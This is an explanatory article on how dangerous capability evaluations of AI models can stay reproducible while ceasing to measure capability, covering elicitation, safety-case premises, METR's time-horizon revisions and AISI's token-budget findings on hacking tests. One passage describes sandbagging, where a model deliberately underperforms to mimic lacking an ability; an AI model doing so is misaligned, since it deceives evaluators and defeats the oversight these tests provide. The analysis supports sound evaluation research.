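# When dangerous capability evaluations stay reproducible but stop measuring the capability

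## What a dangerous capability evaluation measures, and why a repeatable score can mislead

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Testers concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research so much that human oversight falls behind. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before they release a model, and sometimes during training. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as the nonprofit METR also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections to put around it.

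*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of industry practice, describes tests that range from cheap to very expensive. At the cheap end, a developer compares a new model's scores on automated question sets with those of an older model it has already judged safe. A more targeted test checks for one skill that experts consider the bottleneck to a catastrophe, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a pathogen. At the expensive end, researchers simulate a long stretch of an attack, give the model to only some of the participants, and compare the two groups. The difference is called *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists uplift studies among the most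 urgent research needs in biological and chemical security.

Any of these tests can go out of date, and this is hard to see from the results. A team can rerun an old test, get the same score, and conclude that nothing has changed, even though the tools available to attackers have improved so much that the score is now a poor measure of the danger.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A score on a hacking test does not by itself tell anyone whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators get from one to the other by a chain of inference:

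1. They describe a *threat*: who might use the model (or whether the model might act alone), what harm could follow, and what currently stands in the way.
2. They name a *precursor capability*, an ability that they expect a model to show before it can cause that harm.
3. They design *proxy tasks*, which call on the same ability but are safe to run. Nobody can ask a model to help release a real pathogen, so evaluators ask it to troubleshoot a harmless laboratory procedure.
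4. They run the model on the tasks and record a *score*.
5. They compare the score with a *capability threshold*, the level of capability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards.
6. If the model seems to have reached the threshold, the developer applies the *safeguard*. It may restrict access, tighten security, delay the release or stop training.

Many impressive skills are harmless. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. On that view, the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice or by a state laboratory, because they lack different things.

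OpenAI's policy shows the whole chain in use. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company defines two thresholds for hacking. A model is at the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It is at the "Critical" level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. No automated test measures either of these things directly. OpenAI therefore runs proxy tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed the line, and it can follow them with slower work by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all of this and recommends what to do. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety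 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these definitions belong to the version of April 2025.)

In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By September 1 it had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which it outlined in its *Safety overview* (2026).

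The step from score to threshold is the least strictly defined part of the process. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets out thresholds and the corresponding protections, but says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI names its indicative scores in advance but still leaves the final determination to judgement. The meaning of a score can therefore change considerably before the change conflicts with any written rule.

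### A score belongs to a model in a setup

OpenAI's phrase about "the right tools and access" applies to every result in this field. People speak of a model's score on a test, as if the score were a property of the model like its size. It is better to write

S = f(model, tasks, scaffold, tools, token budget, access, scoring)

where S is the score and everything after the model is the *setup*.

- The model is the exact version under test, with whatever training it has had up to that day.
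- The tasks are the problems that evaluators have chosen to stand in for the danger.
- The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, see the result and act again.
- The tools are the things the agent can use inside that loop, such as a command line, a web browser or a debugger.
- The token budget is the most text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that the agent may read and write while attempting a task.
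- Access is what the developer lets the evaluators reach, which may be the public product with all its refusals, a special version that rarely refuses, or the model's internal parameters.
- Scoring is the rule that turns attempts into a number, including what counts as a success and how many tries the agent gets.

In an uplift study, the setup also includes the participants, since an expert and a beginner get different work out of the same model. The function f gives an average. Models answer with some randomness, so the score from a single run will be near S but seldom exactly equal to it.

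Nobody knows the shape of f, and the formula only keeps track of the terms. Because those terms interact, an old score can't be corrected by adding a fixed allowance for better tools. A debugger doesn't help an agent that exhausts its token budget before it can use it, and a bigger budget helps little if the agent's scaffold loses track of what it has already tried.

Evaluators still have a good reason to keep the setup fixed. If they change the scaffold between two models, they cannot tell how much of the difference in score comes from the models. The Frontier Model Forum counts consistent prompting across models among good practices for such comparisons. But a test of danger has to estimate what an attacker could do, and an attacker has no reason to use last year's scaffold. The two aims conflict, and much of the trouble in this field comes from using a setup built for comparison to estimate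 danger.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, further training or more computing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, argues that unless the testers state how they elicited the model, a claim about its capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Three runs at twenty per cent

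A hypothetical test has 100 hacking tasks and a token budget that stops the agent after 200,000 tokens on each task. Evaluators run the same model three times, and it solves 20%, 21% and 20% of the tasks.

This is a good measurement by ordinary standards. It is *reproducible*, meaning that the same model in the same setup gives the same score, within chance variation. Suppose, though, that 20 of the tasks are short enough to finish within the token budget and the other 80 almost never are. The agent solves the short tasks every time, solves one longer task on a lucky run, and runs out of tokens on the rest. The 20% is then a count of the short tasks. A far more skilled model that needed about as many tokens would also score about 20%. With ten times the budget, the original model might solve 25% of the tasks or 80%, and the three runs can't show which. Thirty more runs would shrink the error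 bar, but the score would stay at about 20%. The limit may even make the score more repeatable, because it cuts short the long tasks, whose results would have depended more on luck.

The test lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the capability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) is one of several recent works that apply it to AI agents. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, explains that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it is meant to measure, as in the case above.

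However, a score's validity depends on how it is used. The 20% score is a good measure of what this agent can do with a budget of 200,000 tokens per task, but a bad measure of the model's hacking ability.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" in a statistical sense, to mean how consistently a benchmark distinguishes between the systems it tests. It finds that reliability depends on the scaffolds, the tasks and the set of models being compared. When the leading models score close together, reliability drops even though the benchmark hasn't changed. In the extreme case, called *saturation*, the best models score so high that the test can no longer separate them. A saturated test may give 99% every time. A developer can also no longer use it to argue that a model is not dangerous because it fails the tasks, and needs harder tasks or a different kind of evidence. The invented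 hacking test has much the same defect at a score of 20%, where people would not think to look for it.

### What a failed task proves

If a model completes a task without exploiting a flaw in the scoring, it can do the task. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that it can't. For a given set of tasks and a sound scoring rule, let C be the highest score the model could get with any workable combination of scaffold, tools, budget and access. Each measured score S comes from one such combination, so, apart from chance variation, S ≤ C. The score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the evaluator can't tell from it how far below C it lies.

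An evaluation score can be far below what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. After a project called Naptime built a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% score depended on the scaffold as well as the model, and it understated the model's single-attempt success rate by a factor of fourteen.

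How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on how hard and how well the evaluators tried to elicit it. Let q be the probability that the test would bring out a capability the model really has, and assume that a model without the capability always fails. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the capability by 1/(1 − q). If the elicitation is excellent and q is 0.9, the odds rise tenfold, and a person who started at even odds ends up about 91% sure that the model lacks the capability. If q is 0.2, the odds rise by a quarter, and the same person ends up only about 56% sure.

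The value of q falls over time. Safety depends on whether someone could get the capability out of the model with the tools available at the time. As those tools improve, a frozen test becomes less likely to reveal a capability that they could bring out, so the same failing score is weaker evidence each year that the model lacks it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with current tools and pass the same test with tools released later. It suggests that developers leave a margin for this or treat a result as valid only for a limited period. OpenAI's policy is to treat any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. To raise that bound, it tests with the strongest settings, the best scaffolds it can get and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

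More effort of this kind may not help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which a capable model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a model that lacks the ability. Behavioural tests then cannot establish an upper limit on the model's capability unless it cooperates. In that account, pushing the model harder does not change the limit of detection, but using a more discerning evaluator can.

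### The premises of a safety argument

Developers use test results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find that many of these arguments rely on two assumptions. One is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones appear.

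The first premise needs good proxies as well as good elicitation. Success on the proxy must be *necessary* for the dangerous act, because otherwise a model could fail every proxy task and still cause the same harm by another route. Barnett and Thiergart think the premise is easier to defend for misuse by people than for AI systems acting on their own. Against human attackers, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at getting results out of the model, and they may have advantages, such as access to versions that do not refuse and permission to train the model further. Those advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. For a system acting on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the limit of what it can do, since there is no human attacker to outdo.

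The second premise is about timing. Suppose a developer tests every six months and models go from the precursor to the dangerous capability in three. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, there is an even chance that no test falls within those three months, in which case evaluators first see the precursor when the dangerous capability is already present. There may be no time for a warning at all if the dangerous capability does not depend on the supposed precursor, or if a common cause produces both at once. Better elicitation can be such a cause. A new scaffold could give an already tested model both the precursor and the dangerous capability, with no new training run to prompt another test.

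Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability and should not be the main way of ensuring safety. This is hard to dispute as a claim about every possible setup, but developers often need to show something narrower, for example that an amateur with a few thousand dollars could not get a working attack out of the model in the next six months. A well-run test can support a claim that narrow. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse, though they consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss threats or elicit too little capability. They also acknowledge that elicitation may get easier as developers train models directly to work as agents. If it does, the first premise will be more secure for models that cooperate, and the remaining disagreement will be mainly about whether models do cooperate.

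In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are good measures, and that the elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models depend on versions of these three assumptions and on four others. The precursor capabilities must be necessary for the dangerous capability, the gap between the two must be wide enough, evaluators must keep track of everything that increases capability, and their forecasts must be accurate. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish such a list and justify each item, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development stop if the justifications fall short.

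The last part is much more drastic than the rest. Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, especially those about autonomous systems, so a strict reading would halt frontier development at once. A regulator could usefully require the list without adopting that rule. For example, someone could check the statement "We assume that no likely attacker has a better scaffold than ours" a year later against the scaffolds then in circulation, whereas a score of 20% alone includes no assumption to check.

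## METR's time horizons: new tasks and new testing software

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that METR predicts a model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR prioritizes horizons that help assess whether AI systems could cause harm by acting on their own. Its chart of horizons against release dates is also often cited in public debate about how fast AI is advancing. In January 2026, METR changed both the tasks used for the chart and the software that runs them. It published old and new estimates for some of the same models, which show how much a model's score changes when only the setup is different.

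### From human times to a horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it measures the length of each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.

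METR then tries the model on a small development set and picks a suitable scaffold. METR runs the agent six times per task on a separate, larger set, with limits on tokens and time. (Another METR post gives eight attempts as typical.) An automatic check marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating and check that the agent had enough tokens.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

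P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. The curve is logistic, with an S shape when plotted against the logarithm of human time. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Expressed as odds, the formula gives the chance of success as (h/t)^β. For an imaginary model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, a probability of 80%, and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task, a probability of 20%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, and METR (2026) notes that a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

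A two-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed about half the time across METR's tasks that take people two hours. The agent may work for more or less than two hours, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to have at that length.

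### The January 2026 revision

METR calls the original version of the test TH1 and the revised one TH1.1. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, which left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite. Most of the changed and removed tasks had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

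The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR needed more of them because few of the existing tasks were still too hard for the strongest models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

Part of this gain in precision is not real. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old suite, and had to estimate the rest. It calculates its confidence intervals as if every task length were known exactly, so adding long tasks narrows the interval even if their lengths are guesses.

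METR also replaced Vivaria, the program it had built in 2023 for running agents on tasks, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that many other evaluators use. The switch changed the scaffolds and prompts that the models worked with.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold before they could use tools, and others had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. Two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, have results on the new tasks only from Vivaria, because METR tested them before OpenAI withdrew them. Comparing setups requires *anchor models*, older models that testers keep available and retest. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it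 in the new setup.

### Separating the software from the tasks

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and also ran three of those models on the new tasks in both. This amounts to a *bridging study*, in which the same models are run in the old and new setups to see how much the change moves the scores. The 50% horizons, in minutes, were as follows.

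| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not compared | not compared |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not compared | not compared |

On the old tasks, three horizons fell and two rose when METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect. The geometric mean of the five Inspect-to-Vivaria ratios is 0.94, a drop of about 6%. All the Inspect values lie within the Vivaria confidence intervals, but this is only weak evidence that the software had no effect. As METR points out, those intervals mainly reflect how the horizons might vary with a different draw of tasks, and both measurements used the same tasks.

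METR therefore used a paired t-test, which is more sensitive because it compares scores on the same task and so removes the variation in difficulty between tasks. For each model, METR compared the success rate on every task in the two programs and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concludes that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but does not know why they did better in Vivaria. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 individual tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were statistically significant.

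METR's conclusion that the software had a small effect seems right on average, but it is less secure for any single model. For o3, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Similarly, the new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Some of this variation is surely noise from run to run. But an evaluator who measured the software effect on the old tasks and used it to correct scores on the new ones would have made o3's estimate worse.

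### No single conversion factor

The change in software explains little of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1, so most of it must come from the tasks and from chance. METR published time horizons under both versions for seven models. The ratios below use its rounded values in minutes.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |
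| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, and that of the 1106 version of GPT-4 fell 57%. The largest ratio of new to old horizon is 3.7 times the smallest. The ratios' geometric mean is 0.96, close to no change, but multiplying the old horizons by it would put GPT-5 at 133 minutes, when METR measured 214, and the 1106 version of GPT-4 at 8.2 minutes, when METR measured 3.6.

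A factor that grew with the length of the horizon would fit better, since the weak models' estimates fell and the strong models' rose. It still wouldn't fit Opus 4.5, which has the longest horizon but one of the smaller gains. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The intervals are so wide that it is hard to know how much of this pattern would appear in a second run. METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, and for six of these seven models they do. The exception is the 1106 version of GPT-4, whose new value of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0.

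The update also shortened the estimated doubling time of the longest horizon, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. At the new rate, the horizon multiplies by about 6.9 in a year, instead of about 4.6. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating a pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend line uses the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not retested.

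Suppose a safety policy calls for stronger protections once a model's 50% horizon reaches three hours, a threshold invented for this example. GPT-5 is 42 minutes below the threshold on TH1 and 34 minutes above it on TH1.1, even though neither the model nor the policy has changed.

The policy could use confidence intervals to avoid this. GPT-5's interval was 68 to 281 minutes on the old suite and 117 to 480 on the new one, and both contain the threshold. A cautious rule based on the upper limit would have flagged GPT-5 both times. But it would have flagged o3 only on the new suite, because o3's upper limit rose from 165 minutes to 201.

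If the company had chosen three hours with TH1 in mind, it could instead use an anchor model to convert that threshold to TH1.1. GPT-5 has passed the converted threshold if the anchor is Opus 4.5 (199 minutes), but not if the anchor is GPT-5 itself (279 minutes). A bridging study shows how uncertain the conversion is, but someone still has to decide what the threshold was meant to protect against and which tasks are relevant to that.

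### Running out of long tasks

All these figures date from before March 3, 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its 50% horizon, so a curve that is too shallow overestimates the horizon. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake affected both TH1 and TH1.1, so it may have distorted the ratios between them less than the horizons themselves.

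A 20% error of this kind matters more as the test approaches saturation. METR examined the problem in the post that explained the correction, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours. In one check, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered data showed better performance than the real model's. A steep logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures force a shallower fit, which raises the estimated horizon. Removing them allowed a steeper curve and so lowered the estimate.

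The choice of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate when horizons are this long.

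The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within about a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. One rough correction would reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

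METR judges that most reasonable analyses still give results inside its confidence intervals, and that task selection remains the largest source of uncertainty. But the intervals had become very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper limit is twelve times the lower, which is about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the test could hardly distinguish between levels of capability in this range.

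On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current suite. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. According to METR, TH1.1 could no longer distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a much longer horizon.

### The suite of November 2026

On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a replacement suite, TH2, which includes more open-ended and much longer tasks than TH1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

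A working week is about eleven times GPT-5's 214-minute time horizon on TH1.1, but measuring GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 would require running GPT-5 on the new tasks too. Even the January revision, which kept two thirds of its tasks in some form, changed GPT-5's time horizon by 55%.

Unlike the open-ended tasks, METR's earlier tasks all had answers that a program could check. Developers train models heavily on such tasks, because a program that can check an answer can also be used to reward it in training. METR wanted to know how far the gains carry over to work that calls for judgment, which matters for forecasting when AI could automate AI research. METR had studied the same question inside one company two weeks earlier, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

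Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. It is not obvious how this rating fits with the finding that no design was useful, or with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

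When METR's staff grade a design instead of checking it automatically, the score depends on their standards. A later team with higher standards could give the same model a lower score, and would have to regrade some of the old designs to find out whether its standards explained the difference. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. The tasks may still be better evidence about automated research than another hundred coding tasks would be, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the move to them.

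### The trend and the hours

METR argues that its trend is exponential because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fit the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. In other domains it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. A critic of the chart, replying to readers of the publication Transformer, objected that the other domains provide weaker support than they seem to, because many of their human times are also guesses, their tasks are no more realistic, and developers train their models to do well on all of them. If all the domains share the same errors, agreement between them doesn't remove those errors.

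A reanalysis from late November supports METR's estimate of the growth rate but undermines confidence in the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

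The two findings are compatible because, if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the doubling time does not change. A forecaster can tolerate this error, since at 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a predicted date by about five months. The error is much more serious for the hypothetical three-hour threshold, because a measured horizon of three hours could mean a true horizon anywhere between 78 minutes and nearly seven hours.

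ErnestScribbler describes one error that could change the doubling time as well. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Only METR has the data to test this.

The scale may be uneven in any case. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the human time t makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible function f(log t), the same for all models, and fitted its shape to the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes f is nearly flat, so tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Elsewhere f is close to METR's straight line. Going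 from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's method also predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's method did, on all twelve measures they tried.

The 57% fall for the 1106 version of GPT-4 in the January ratios may mean very little. Both of its values, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, lie in the flat stretch, where human time is a poor guide to difficulty and the point at which a model succeeds half the time is hard to locate. GPT-5's values lie well outside that stretch, so its rise needs another explanation.

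Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart seems to show accurately which models are better at METR's tasks, and by roughly how much. The hours on its vertical axis are less reliable, and any threshold set in hours depends on them.

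Time horizons may also be shorter on real work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with horizons that others had extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities, and finds a gap of a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google at an 80% success rate. This counts against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements. But METR's measured horizons apply to self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

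The data so far also provide little basis for forecasting. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four statistical models fit the TH1.1 data about equally well, with similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks may not continue the straight line. If difficulty is flat between, say, 40 and 200 hours, horizons could rise rapidly through that range with little change in what AI models can do. Real progress would look like a stall over a range where difficulty rises steeply.

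## Hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute: what a token limit hides

METR's time horizons mostly concern software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for hacking in much the same way, usually at an 80% success rate. In 2026 it studied how much these estimates depend on the token budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14.

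AISI has two kinds of hacking test. One kind is the narrow task, which calls for a particular skill. The agent must get into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so a program can check whether it succeeded. The full suite has 96 of these tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. They range from tasks for technical people with no security background to ones that normally require ten or more years of experience.

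The other kind is the *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

### Why evaluators cap tokens

An agent that rereads its earlier work at every step can use millions of tokens on one task. A token cap limits spending and lets evaluators compare models on equal terms, but evaluators who set one assume that a larger budget would hardly change the score.

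This was roughly true for older models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explained in March 2026 that many of them lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches. Their scores levelled off early, so a token limit above that point saved money and hid little.

AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own hacking tests on AI models, checked whether this still held. Each ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or passes through the agent's loop. Both condensed the record of the agent's earlier work to fit within the amount of text a model can take in at once. Older models gained from the larger budgets, but newer ones gained more and made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. Models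 solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in the 71-task version of the suite that AISI used for a later paper.

The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds between five and six points. If a developer had set an indicative threshold at 20%, whether this model crossed it would depend on the token budget.

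AISI could not say exactly how much of the effect came from the models and how much from the scaffold. It also warns that it made too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

### The capability curve

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* proposed that evaluators replace the single score with a *capability curve*, which plots a model's score against its token budget while the rest of the setup stays the same. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound on the model's capability. METR (2026) also treats ability as a score that depends on spending. METR thinks that on most of today's tasks, an agent's curve flattens sooner than a person's.

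Many of the underlying data appear in a June paper from the institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. For the narrow hacking tasks, the researchers reused AISI's results for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with five attempts at each of 71 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, then calculated the score at any smaller budget, without a separate run, as the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. This assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have approached the task in the same way.

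All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but "improving" only meant gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the last doubling of the budget. With 355 attempts per model, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens were enough to meet that threshold, so some of the models may have had little left to gain.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress from older to newer models into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts, *reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it uses to solve them. On the hacking tasks, newer models did better on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

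A low token cap hides much of this, and can hide more with each generation of models. AISI had estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the year before its July post, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. AISI had used the same cap for every model to compare them fairly, but the comparison still understated how fast they were improving.

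### One long run or many short ones

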